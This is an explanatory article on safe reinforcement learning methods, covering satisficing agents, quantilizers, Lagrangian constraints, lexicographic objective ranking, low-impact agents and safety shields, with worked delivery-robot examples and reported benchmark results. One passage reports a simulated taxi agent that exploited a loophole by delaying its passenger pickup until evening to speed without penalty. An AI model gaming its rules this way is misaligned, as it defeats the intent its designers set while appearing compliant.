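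Giving the agent a target range instead of a single value leaves it more policies to choose from, and the proof still holds. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent may start as a satisficer, with a range that extends up to the maximum, but not remain one, because the range can shrink as the agent passes it on, and its upper end can fall below the maximum.

### Learning the values instead of knowing them

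A reinforcement learning agent usually has no such model and must estimate the limits from experience. Clément Dumas tried this during a two-month internship with Heitzig, before the project settled on planning with a known model. He adapted Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values after every step, and the deep Q-network.

Dumas's simplest agent aimed, in every state, for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. In a bandit, the average return rises linearly with λ, but it may not when actions affect later states. In one small environment he constructed, the average return is 20λ², so setting λ to one half yields 5 instead of the halfway value of 10. A designer who wants a particular return therefore doesn't know which λ to set.

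Dumas next gave the agent the return itself as a target and compared two ways of updating it. The obvious way is to subtract each reward from what remains to be collected, but this fails after an unexpectedly large reward. In his example, an agent with a target of 10 has an even chance of collecting 15 at once, which leaves −5 to collect when no action can reduce the total. It hits 10 in the other half of cases, so it averages 12.5. Rescaling the target, as in step 4 above, avoids this problem in theory.

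In the experiments, subtraction gave the more stable results. Rescaling needs accurate value estimates, whereas ordinary Q-learning only needs to rank the actions correctly. Suppose two actions are really worth 4 and 10, and the agent estimates them at 2 and 5. A maximiser still takes the better action. An agent with a target of 5 should take the better action one time in six to average 5, but its estimates lead it to take that action every time, so it receives 10.

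Dumas's agents made this kind of mistake early in training, when their estimates were too low, so they took the highest-valued actions and overshot. In a bandit with several rounds per episode, one modified version later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of each episode, and its average settled near the target. Elsewhere, rescaling often failed to converge. The agent had to learn three sets of values, one for its own policy and one each for the upper and lower limits. Each set depended on a policy that in turn depended on all three. As random exploration decreased, agents got stuck on policies that missed the target.

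A final version learned the upper and lower limits separately. After 100,000 training steps, the estimates were still too low in the bandit and in a boat-racing game on a grid, although the corresponding policies had already stabilized. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction on both tasks. The method still performed poorly on a third task, finding the exit of an empty grid. Dumas suspected, but did not test, that the agent learning the lower limit had mostly stayed in a corner while the one learning the upper limit headed for the exit, so each had learned little about the states the other visited.

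These failures reveal a problem with a way of estimating values, but they don't invalidate the planning proof. They still matter to anyone who wants to use the designs outside small, fully described environments. Dima and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which learning looked workable with a single measure.

### Eight parcels and too many collisions

Even with a perfect model, hitting the target can be unsafe. If the delivery robot's target is 8 parcels a day, it can take route C on about 45% of days and route A on the rest, with an average collision risk of about 2.4%. It can also take C on about 29% of days and B on the rest, with a risk of about 2.2%. An operator who tolerates at most 2% would reject both options, but the algorithm treats them as equally acceptable because collisions don't count toward the total.

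If the designer can name the harm in advance, they can add it as a second measure in the version by Dima and colleagues, where the target is a set of acceptable combinations. For the robot, the attainable combinations of parcels and collision risk form a triangle whose corners are the three routes. Delivering 8 parcels carries a risk between about 2.2% and 2.4%, so a limit of 2% makes the target infeasible, and the designer can calculate this before the robot leaves the depot. Within the limit, the robot can deliver at most 7.85 parcels on average, by taking B three days out of four and C on the fourth.

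A longer task has many more than three policies, and the set of attainable combinations can have too many corners to compute exactly in practice. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simpler shape inside it, with one more corner than there are measures. This is a triangle for two measures and a four-cornered pyramid for three. Each corner represents the expected totals of one fixed policy. The agent passes its set of acceptable combinations from state to state much as before, moving it and, if necessary, shrinking it to fit inside the next shape.

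If the acceptable set is also a shape of this kind, the computing time for each decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and at most with the fourth power of the number of measures. Going from two measures to four can therefore multiply the time by up to sixteen. The number of states affects only the preparation, which takes time in proportion to the number of possible transitions. The preparation also includes a search for suitable corner policies, for which Dima and colleagues have no proof. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures d from one to eight, in random environments with ten steps and two actions per state, and the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average.

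### Choosing among the ways to hit the target

Because nobody can list every possible harm as a measure, Heitzig and his collaborators hope to guard against unlisted harms by using the agent's freedom to choose among the many policies that hit a given target. In the version with several measures, the agent freely selects any available action, adds other actions as counterweights to bring the average back to the target, and makes the first action as probable as possible while still meeting the target.

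Dima and colleagues propose two safety criteria for that choice. *Disordering potential* measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is the largest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, that any policy could produce in the sequence of states to come:

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a))

The sum runs over the available actions, and H(s, a) is the same quantity after action a. At a junction of two streets, each with a single predictable continuation, the potential is log 2, or about 0.7. With a hundred such streets it is about 4.6. An agent that prefers low values avoids states where a failure could lead almost anywhere, and Dima and colleagues relate this, more loosely, to avoiding power. The criterion does not measure harm, so a hundred harmless streets score higher than two streets, even when one of the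 two ends at a cliff.

Their other safety criterion is *deviation from a default policy*, which might be learned by watching people do similar tasks. The agent compares the probability it would give each action with the probability under the default, and prefers plans that keep the two close. The project has also proposed measuring how far a task's final state is from its initial state. A separate criterion, low variance of the total, concerns performance more than safety.

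Dima and colleagues have the agent draw actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−β × score), where the score is any of these safety scores and β sets how much it matters. With β at 1, an action that scores 0 is about 7.4 times as likely as one that scores 2. The agent should not simply minimise the score, because a flawed safety score is one more proxy to over-optimise. Dima and colleagues also regard the randomness as a safety measure in itself, since an action picked at random is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

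That argument holds only if harmful options are rare among those that hit the target, and they are not rare for the delivery robot. Routes A and B both average fewer than 8 parcels, so every policy that averages 8 must use C on at least 29% of days. A good criterion would choose mixing C with B over mixing C with A, but only a lower target would bring the risk under 2%.

There is little experimental evidence on the criteria. Besides the simulations of how much computation is needed, Dima and colleagues show one run on a five-by-five grid, in which an agent makes ten moves and its acceptable set shrinks smoothly to a point inside the original set. Neither the simulations nor the run uses a safety criterion. SatisfIA plans to simulate its agents in environments that include the AI safety gridworlds, a set of small safety test environments.

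Two simple scores meant to prevent extreme actions failed in an example that the designers worked out by hand, because the scores looked only one step ahead. In the example, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. The first score was meant to keep the agent's targets away from the ends of the feasible range, but the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then did nothing for the rest of the week. The second score favoured moderate daily changes, but the agent idled for four days, picked two apples on the fifth, and picked six on each of the last two. The project therefore moved on to criteria that take the whole future into account, such as disordering potential.

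### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described in a 2016 workshop paper, is also meant to stay close to what people do. The designer supplies a base distribution, a list of actions with the probability that, say, a competent person would take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action from that part at random. MIRI presents this as a way to make satisficing precise, with the threshold defined by rank instead of a target value.

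Suppose experienced drivers take route A on 60% of days, B on 30% and C on 10%. The top 40% of days by deliveries are then all the B and C days. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 takes C a quarter of the time and B otherwise. It delivers 7.85 parcels on average with a 2% collision risk, while the drivers average 6.74 parcels with a 0.92% risk.

Nobody told it about collisions. Its protection comes from a bound that holds for any cost, including costs the designer never thought of, as long as they cannot be negative:

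expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

For the robot, the limit is 0.92% / 0.4, or 2.3%. The limit holds because discarding everything outside the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the average cost by at most 1/q too. If people take an action once in a million days, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in a hundred thousand days, while a maximiser might take it every day. *When to use quantilization* adds that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility of all strategies that keep every action's probability within 1/q times its base value.

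A penalty for unusual actions does not give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent that maximises utility minus such a penalty still tends to settle on one action, and the hidden harm from that action can be unlimited. The random choice that Dima and colleagues recommend makes this less likely, but they do not prove a comparable limit on harm for their default-policy criterion.

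The quantilizer's risk and performance then depend on the base distribution. If the drivers had taken C on half their days, the top 40% would consist of C alone, and the quantilizer would run a 5% risk every day. If they had never taken C, the quantilizer wouldn't either, and it could not average more than 7 parcels. The bound limits only how much worse than the drivers the quantilizer can be, so it gives little assurance of safety where the drivers are already dangerous.

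Lowering q from 1, which is plain imitation, to 0.1 raises the limit on hidden harm from the drivers' level to ten times that level. The worst-case guarantee improves only if the measured gain outweighs that increase. *When to use quantilization* concludes that this happens only if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation gives the better guarantee for many reward functions.

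The condition that costs cannot be negative also rules out many cases. Suppose that people's actions have unmeasured effects, half of them good and half bad, which cancel out on average. The base distribution then has an expected cost of zero, but the top fraction might contain only the actions with bad effects, so the quantilizer's expected cost could exceed the zero bound that the formula would give. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only full imitation keeps any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* considers that assumption appropriate for a fully general, autonomous task, where each action has complex later consequences, and leaves open whether narrower tasks meet Taylor's condition.

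Quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated decisions. With q = 0.1, an action can become ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and a series of three actions a thousand times as likely. If the harm comes from the series as a whole, as when a robot buys three chemicals that are dangerous only together, the limit on harm is a hundred times weaker than for one decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps, generalising an earlier treatment of repeated games that assumed independent harms. Its algorithm finds the policy in polynomial time, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary maximisation.

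## How is a minimum standard enforced while another goal is maximised?

Most operators would rather a delivery robot carry as many parcels as it safely can than aim for a fixed number. Researchers have two main ways to train an agent for this. One is to penalise collisions and adjust the penalty until the agent keeps them within a set limit. The other is to rank safety above deliveries, so that the number of parcels matters only when choosing among routes that are safe enough.

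### A price for collisions

Constraint methods treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step brings a cost as well as a reward. As before, the agent maximises its expected return E[G] while keeping its expected cost E[K] within a limit d. Learning algorithms improve a policy by raising a single score, so designers combine return and cost in a formula called the Lagrangian:

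L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[K] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For the robot, λ is the number of parcels that would make up for one collision. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy on E[G] − λE[K], leaving λ as it is.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(E[K] − d)), where η is a step size.

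The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays under the limit with room to spare. Suppose the limit is a 2% collision risk, λ currently stands at 80, and η is 200. The three routes then score as follows:

| Route | Mean parcels | Collision risk | Score at λ = 80 | Score at λ = 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.2% | 5.84 | 5.83 |
| B | 7 | 1% | 6.20 | 6.14 |
| C | 10.4 | 5% | 6.40 | 6.10 |

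At λ = 80, route C scores highest, so the robot takes it. C's risk exceeds the limit by 0.03, so λ rises by 200 × 0.03 = 6, to 86. B now scores highest, so the robot switches to it. B's risk is 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls by 2, to 84, and C scores highest again. From then on, training repeats a cycle of four updates, one with C and three with B.

The average risk over this cycle is exactly 2%, but no single policy in it has that risk. If training stops when λ is 84, the robot will take C every day at a risk of 5%. To get a 2% risk, the designer must let the policy choose between B and C at random, or keep the policies from the whole cycle and alternate between them. A neural network policy changes gradually instead of jumping between routes, but it can overshoot too, because λ adds up all past violations and so reacts late.

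The algorithm also has to estimate the risk from experience. A robot whose true risk is 2% per day will go through 100 practice days without a collision about 13% of the time, and λ will then fall even though the true risk is not below the limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) also points out that replacing the constrained problem with the Lagrangian assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin.

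### How well the limits hold

The 2017 algorithm Constrained Policy Optimization was an early attempt to avoid choosing a penalty. Qiu, Wang and colleagues explain in *LPPG-RL* (2026) that it solves a small optimisation problem at every update, considering only policies close to the current one, and that it needs accurate cost estimates and a lot of computation. Safety Gym (2019) supplied standard tests, in which simulated robots press buttons or push objects while avoiding obstacles and forbidden areas. Researchers still use these tasks, for example in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026).

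Lagrangian methods now dominate safe reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025). One popular variant uses a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, to reduce the swings around the limit. The controller responds to the current violation, its rate of change, and the accumulated total of past violations.

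Agents still break their limits often. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured violations during training on two tasks with a simulated car. On the button task, the plain Lagrangian method violated the limit about 90% of the time, the PID variant 85%, and the paper's own method, which uses a controller that estimates and counteracts disturbances, 50%. On CarCircle, the figures were 47%, 53% and 21% respectively. Some violation during training is expected because λ rises only when the limit is violated.

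Finished policies can be unsafe too. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained a Lagrangian agent to keep a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor within safe bounds. The final policies had violation rates of 43% on the pendulum and 59% on the quadrotor. The pendulum figure varied by about 49 percentage points between runs, which suggests that some runs almost never broke the bounds and others almost always did. A competing agent had no violations by construction, because a filter overrode its unsafe actions.

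The choice of learning algorithm also matters. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems, found that no method was best on every problem, but that Lagrangian methods that kept each policy update small gave good trade-offs between reward and constraint violations. Lagrangian methods that learned from old experience were less consistent, possibly because the old data misrepresented how much the current policy would violate the constraints.

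### What an average lets through

An agent may meet its limit and still do things the operator would not accept. Under a 2% limit, the robot does best with the earlier mixture of three days on B to one on C, which averages 7.85 parcels. This mixture meets the limit on average, but the robot takes a 5% risk on each day it uses C. In a year of 240 working days, it averages 1.8 collisions over the 180 days on B and 3 over the 60 days on C.

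The robot can take C on some days because the risk on B is low. If the limit applied to each day's route, the robot would take B every day, delivering 204 fewer parcels a year and causing 2.4 fewer collisions. That is 85 parcels per collision, the value of λ at which B and C score the same. An operator who sets a 2% limit on the average has therefore accepted one more collision for every 85 extra parcels, perhaps without knowing it.

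Skalse and colleagues mention algorithms that limit the probability of a high cost instead of the average cost. These help when costs vary in size, because they can rule out a policy whose cost is usually low but occasionally disastrous. They make no difference to the robot, because its cost on any day is either 0 or 1, so its average cost is already the probability of a collision.

### Ranking instead of pricing

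Thresholded lexicographic ordering does without a price. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, trace its use in reinforcement learning to a 1998 paper by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári. The resulting algorithm, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, learns separate action values for each objective. In every state the agent then chooses as follows:

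1. It takes the most important objective and clips each action value at the threshold, so that any value above the threshold counts as equal to it.
2. It keeps the actions with the highest clipped value and discards the others.
3. It does the same with the next objective, using only the actions it has kept.
4. It lets the last objective, which has no threshold, decide among the remaining actions.

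This is straightforward for a single choice, such as the robot's choice of route. For a series of choices, the agent has to learn its action values, and the usual method for learning them no longer works.

Ordinary Q-learning applies the earlier recursion for action values to the best action in each next state, a rule called the Bellman equation. The equation holds because the best plan for the whole task is also the best plan from every later state onwards. Clipping values at the threshold can make the calculation wrong. Suppose the threshold is 5 parcels, and a street leads with equal probability to a block where the agent can deliver 10 parcels or to one where it can deliver none. The street yields 5 parcels on average, which meets the threshold. But if the agent first clips the values of the two blocks to 5 and 0, it calculates an average of 2.5 and rejects the street. Li and Czarnecki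 (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that the 1998 recursion can underestimate values in this way, and that policies based on it can be arbitrarily bad.

Li and Czarnecki also show that small estimation errors can make a safe action appear to fall below the safety threshold. For a driving agent that receives −1 for a collision, discounts future rewards by 1% per step, and has a threshold of −0.5, an error of more than about 0.005 in a neural network's estimate is enough. They therefore leave the learned values unclipped and apply the threshold only when the agent chooses an action.

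Another difficulty is that the right action can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Of two delivery robots at the same corner, one that has delivered five parcels by noon has met its threshold and can turn to its next objective, while one that has delivered none cannot. If the state records only the corner, both robots have the same action values. Tercan and Prabhu credit Peter Vamplew and others with showing in 2011 that the method fails for this reason when the thresholded objective gives rewards before the episode ends. Adding the number of parcels delivered to the state avoids the problem but gives the agent many more states to learn about.

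### The agent that never arrives

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a very common kind of task, where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid trouble on the way. In their example, a small maze, the goal is two squares above the start with a bad tile in between, and a detour around the tile takes four steps. The agent receives its main reward only at the goal.

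Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each step of delay reduces this by 10%. At the start, moving up towards the bad tile has a value of 90, and moving right to begin the detour has a value of 72.9. With any threshold above 72.9, the agent moves up and crosses the bad tile. With a lower threshold, it can begin the detour, but every later action also meets the threshold. Next to the goal, even walking into the wall has a value of 90, because the agent could still enter the goal one step later. Entering the goal and bumping into the wall forever are equally good at avoiding bad tiles, so the agent has no reason to finish.

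The action values are misleading because they are calculated as if the agent will head straight for the goal after the current step, when it will actually apply the same lenient test again. This would not matter if the secondary aim were to save time, since the agent would then head for the goal anyway.

Li and Czarnecki replaced the fixed threshold with slack, which accepts any action whose value is within a set distance of the best action's value in that state. This does not help in the maze, because the slack must be at least 90 − 72.9 = 17.1 to permit the detour at the start, but less than 100 − 90 = 10 to make the agent enter the goal. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that one slack value can meet both requirements only if each step of delay cuts the reward by more than about 38%.

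With slack, the policy's total shortfall on an objective is guaranteed to be at most the slack divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. But this guarantee can be very weak. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted shortfall is 1, which is as large as the collision penalty for Li and Czarnecki's driving agent.

### Algorithms that learn a ranking

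Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms for strict rankings of objectives, which have no thresholds. The value-based algorithms go through the objectives in order, each time keeping all actions whose value is within a small tolerance of the best. Skalse and colleagues proved that these algorithms converge to the right policy in finite environments if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. A designer usually cannot know that difference beforehand.

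The policy-based algorithms use Lagrange multipliers. Let J₁ be the expected return on the top objective, k₁ the level it has reached after training, and τ a small tolerance. The agent then maximises the next objective subject to

J₁ ≥ k₁ − τ

and adjusts a multiplier for this condition just as for a collision limit. The designer doesn't have to supply the threshold k₁, because the agent discovers how much is attainable. In practice the algorithm trains all the objectives at once, with slower learning rates for the lower ones, and converges as if it had trained them in order. Skalse and colleagues recommend this for designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but do not know how safe it can be. The guarantee concerns the final policy and not the behaviour during learning.

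They compared these algorithms with three constrained methods, running each ten times in each environment:

| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Balance a pole without leaving a safe zone | All but one constrained method learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward |
| GridNav | Reach a goal quickly while avoiding unsafe squares, with random disturbances | The value-based lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based ones earned the most, and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods |
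| Intersection | Drive through dense traffic | All agents incurred about the same collision cost as one acting at random |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the lexicographic agents had to minimise cost, while the constrained agents only had to keep it within bounds. The GridNav result shows that when safety has strict priority, an agent can end up making no progress because it may not give up any safety in exchange.

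Strict ranking also has no place for "good enough", so Tercan and Prabhu built an algorithm for thresholds. It adjusts the policy directly, which avoids the faulty recursion. Each update aims to improve the most important objective that is still below its threshold, with a correction that should prevent harm to the objectives ranked above it. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 out of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, the kind on which the older method fails, 4 out of 10 did, so the method can solve such tasks but is unreliable. Qiu and colleagues object that it also needs repeated tuning to match the thresholds to the scale of each reward. Their own variant, which divides the training between priority levels, did better in a simulated navigation task.

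### A margin for breaking rules

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, ranks rule-following above reward in a system for agents that have to obey social and legal norms. He then allows an exception. In his example, an agent has three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Under a strict ranking, the agent chooses action a. With a tolerance margin of 0.3 violations, actions a and c both pass, and the agent chooses c. The margin also prevents the agent from rejecting a good action over a tiny error in values it is still learning.

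Alcaraz tested this with a simulated taxi that was not allowed to drive on the pavement. With a margin of one violation, the taxi cut across a piece of pavement and earned more than the strict version. But the margin applies separately to each decision, so small violations can add up. An agent that accepts an action like c ten times in a row will commit two violations on average, even though no single decision exceeds the margin of 0.3.

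Even the strict taxi found a way around a rule. In one version of the task, it was allowed to speed in the evening if it had a passenger, and it received no penalty for waiting without one. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger. It committed no violations, so it scored perfectly on the top objective.

### Bottles, boxes and doors

Designers cannot write a norm for every kind of damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that agents should disturb their surroundings as little as possible while doing their task. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a second objective and combined it with the task using lexicographic rules.

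Their measure of impact depends on how far the surroundings differ from their original condition, and the agent's impact reward at each step is the change in that measure. The agent loses a point for opening a door and regains it for closing the door again, so its final total reflects only the damage that remains. This also avoids the problem with past rewards described above, because the agent can work out its total so far from the current state of its surroundings.

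The agents' test environments are small grids. In the two bottle tasks, the agent carries two bottles along a row of five squares, earning 25 points for each delivery and losing one for each move. The Farama Foundation's *breakable bottles*, a public version of these tasks, lets the agent move left, move right, or pick up a bottle. Carrying both bottles together saves a round trip of eight moves, but the agent has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three middle squares, or about 27% for the whole crossing. In one version a dropped bottle breaks, and in the other the agent can pick it up again. In a third task, a box blocks the way. The agent can quickly push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take more steps to move it aside reversibly. Each task also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that includes a penalty for lasting damage.

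In the fourth task the agent has to cross a building, and reaching the other side earns 50 points less one per move:

| Route | Moves | Reward for the task | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 6 | 44 | at most 34 |
| Through the doors, closing them | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| Round by the corridor | 10 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that maximises the task reward leaves the doors open. If a threshold on side effects rules out any lasting change, the agent takes the faster of the other two routes, as the designers intended. If the threshold is on the task reward instead, the outcome depends on where it is set. A threshold of 43 points allows only the route with open doors. A threshold of 40 allows all three routes, and the agent then avoids side effects, but it has no reason to prefer closing the doors to taking the longer walk. To set a threshold on the task, the designer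 therefore has to know roughly how much a careful agent can earn, which isn't necessary for ruling out lasting change in this example.

After training, an agent with its threshold on side effects performs optimally in all four tasks. During training, however, its performance in the version with breakable bottles can stall for around 2,000 of the 5,000 episodes. Random exploration sometimes leaves the agent in a position where every action that would finish the task carries too much risk of a breakage, and it then stops doing anything useful. The problem fades as the agent explores less and no longer gets into such positions.

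Vamplew and colleagues also identified a previously unreported problem with noisy value estimates. A small error changes the result only slightly when an agent adds its objectives together, but it can move an action across a threshold and change the decision completely. For instance, if the limit on risk is 1%, an action with a true risk of 0.99% fails the test if the agent overestimates that risk by 0.02 percentage points, no matter how useful the action is.

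### When no policy complies

The Lagrangian method and ranking differ most when the threshold cannot be met. Suppose the operator sets a collision limit of 0.1%, but the safest route, A, has a risk of 0.2%. The Lagrangian method raises λ, and once λ passes 125 the robot takes A every day. Because A still exceeds the limit by 0.001, λ keeps growing without limit, by 0.2 per update at the earlier step size.

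In this example the robot still ends up on the safest route, but the growing multiplier causes two problems. At λ = 10,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated risk counts as much as one parcel, so the robot's choice between similar routes depends on noise. The multiplier also falls slowly. If the operator relaxes the limit to 2% when λ has reached 2,125, it takes more than 550 updates for λ to fall far enough for the robot to try B. A designer can cap λ, but once it reaches the cap it acts as a fixed penalty, which the updates were supposed to replace.

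A lexicographic robot that puts safety first needs no adjustment. None of the routes reaches the safety threshold, so clipping leaves their values unchanged and the robot takes A, the safest. It would compare parcels only if another route were exactly as safe. The robot now maximises safety, so it would turn down a route with twelve parcels and a 0.21% risk.

The contrast is sharper with several thresholds. An operator might require a risk of at most 0.5% and an average of at least 7 parcels, but no mixture of the three routes can meet both conditions. Qiu and colleagues criticise constrained methods for treating such conditions as an unordered set, which leaves the problem without a solution when they conflict. Both multipliers then keep growing, and which condition the agent violates depends on the step sizes and the units of measurement. With a ranking, the designer specifies which condition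 matters more. Tercan and Prabhu point out that a designer can also combine the approaches by solving the constrained problem with only the most important condition, then adding the others in order of importance until no policy satisfies them all.

The ranking protects safety only if the agent can tell safer actions from more dangerous ones. In the Intersection test, none of the agents learned to avoid collisions, but the lexicographic ones still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but an operator would probably prefer a car to stop if it crashes about as often as one driving at random.

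An agent can often stop, and this option can make an otherwise unreachable limit achievable. Suppose the robot can stay in the depot, where it delivers no parcels and has no collisions. It can then meet the 0.1% limit by staying there on half its days and taking A, whose risk is 0.2%, on the others, for an average of 3 parcels a day. This is the best policy when the limit applies to the average risk. A lexicographic robot that applies the threshold to each day's choice rejects A and never leaves the depot.

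## Can every single action be held to the standard?

A limit on average risk lets a delivery robot take a dangerous route on some days if it is careful on others. A stricter standard rules out any action whose own risk exceeds a threshold, however safe the rest of the robot's behaviour is. Researchers usually enforce this standard with a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that fail. The filter that prevented all violations in *Learning When to Act* is one example.

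Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, trace shields to the Simplex Architecture, a 1998 design for upgrading control systems safely. Early shields for reinforcement learning needed a model of the environment, which designers wrote in advance using pessimistic assumptions about what could happen. Many newer shields estimate the probability of an accident and compare it with a threshold.

### How a shield works

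RECREG, the shield that Goodall and Belardinelli designed, goes through four steps each time the agent acts:

1. The learner proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. The shield estimates R(s, a), the probability that the agent will ever break the safety rule if it takes a now and follows a backup policy from then on. The backup policy ignores reward and only tries to avoid breaking the rule.
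3. If R(s, a) is below the threshold, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the backup policy's action.

The learner proposes again at the next step, so the backup policy keeps control only while the learner's proposals fail. The estimate follows a recursion like the one for action values:

R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′. R(s′) is 1 if the rule is broken in s′, and otherwise it is the risk of following the backup policy from s′ onwards.

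The estimate has to cover future steps because an action can be harmless now and leave no acceptable action later. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the robot could turn into a steep street. The turn itself cannot cause a collision, but the street is icy on one day in ten, and on ice even braking ends in a collision one time in five. If the street is dry, braking always works. The risk of turning is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the shield rejects it. A shield that checked only the next moment would approve the turn, and on an icy day no later action would meet the threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli give the examples of a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. They assume that any unacceptable risk shows up within a fixed number of steps, so the shield only has to look that far ahead.

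Some rules depend on earlier events, such as which parcels the agent has already delivered, so the agent has to keep track of them. In one test, on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps.

### Assuming the worst

An earlier method, from *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), estimated risk more pessimistically. The paper compares the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off for a moment, lands, and stays up a little longer each time. The agent starts with a rough belief about the effects of its actions and can observe which nearby states are dangerous. To estimate an action's risk, it assumes that it will make the worst possible choice at every later step it considers.

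Suppose the worst choice on the steep street is to accelerate, which causes a collision 30% of the time on a dry road and 60% on ice. The pessimistic estimate for turning is then 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%, compared with 2% if the backup policy takes over. The same threshold can therefore be strict or lenient depending on which estimate is used.

The agent rejects any action whose estimated risk reaches a critical threshold, which the designer sets before training. In unfamiliar states, it allows only the action with the lowest estimated risk and looks as far ahead as it can see. As it gains experience, it allows more of the actions below the threshold and looks less far ahead, eventually only one step. By then it must rely on its learned action values to avoid more distant dangers.

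Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on a slippery grid where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe squares. Without the method, 36.48% of the 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe square, and with it none did. In a Pacman game with over 80,000 states, the method reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77%. They chose the grid's critical threshold, 0.82, to suit how slippery the grid was. They recommend a conservative threshold when the environment is unknown, so the grid result may not carry over.

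The threshold can also change the policy that the agent ends up learning. It affects only training unless the best policy depends on a blocked action, in which case the agent has to settle for another policy. A designer who chose the threshold only to prevent accidents during training may therefore get a different final policy. Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a grid that offers two ways to reach the target.

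### Dividing up the risk

Because small risks add up over many steps, a designer using RECREG sets a total risk ε for the whole episode and divides it into a budget ε_t for each step:

ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … ≤ ε

If the robot makes 20 decisions a day and the total risk allowed is 2%, dividing it equally gives the 0.1% threshold used above. Goodall and Belardinelli state a guarantee that the shielded agent's total risk is at most ε, whatever actions the learner proposes. The guarantee assumes that the backup policy alone would keep the risk below ε from the starting states. A backup policy that has barely begun training is unlikely to meet this condition, so the designer may have to supply one that does.

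The condition has to be somewhat stronger. Suppose the total risk allowed, ε, is 10% over two steps, with a budget of 5% for each. Every action at the first step has a 9% risk, so the shield uses the backup policy. At the second step the backup policy could avoid all risk, but the learner proposes an action with a 4.9% risk, and the shield approves it. The overall risk is 9% + 91% × 4.9%, or about 13.5%, whereas the backup policy alone would have kept it to 9%. The printed proof assumes that every earlier step stayed within its budget, but a backup action may exceed it. The guarantee holds if the backup policy's risk from the start and all the step budgets total at most ε.

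If the designer supplies the exact probability of every transition, the shield can calculate the risks, and the guarantee applies from the first episode. Otherwise, RECREG either builds a model by counting what happens after each action or learns the risks directly, much as Q-learning learns action values. In both cases, the guarantee applies only once the estimates are good.

For the version that counts, the agent must have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² and to the number of states. H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, and ε′ is a margin of error smaller than the step's budget. If H is 10 and the budget is 0.1%, (H/ε′)² is more than 100 million. These trials would have to include the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to prevent.

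### Test results

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact version of RECREG with ProbShield, a 2025 method that also needs the exact probabilities:

| Environment | Permitted risk | RECREG: risk | RECREG: return | ProbShield: risk | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 4.9% | −21.4 | 1.0% | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0% | 1.00 | 2.2% | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 1% | 0.3% | 26.3 | 1.5% | 19.0 |
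| Mini Pacman | 1% | 0.3% | 0.995 | 0.7% | 0.966 |

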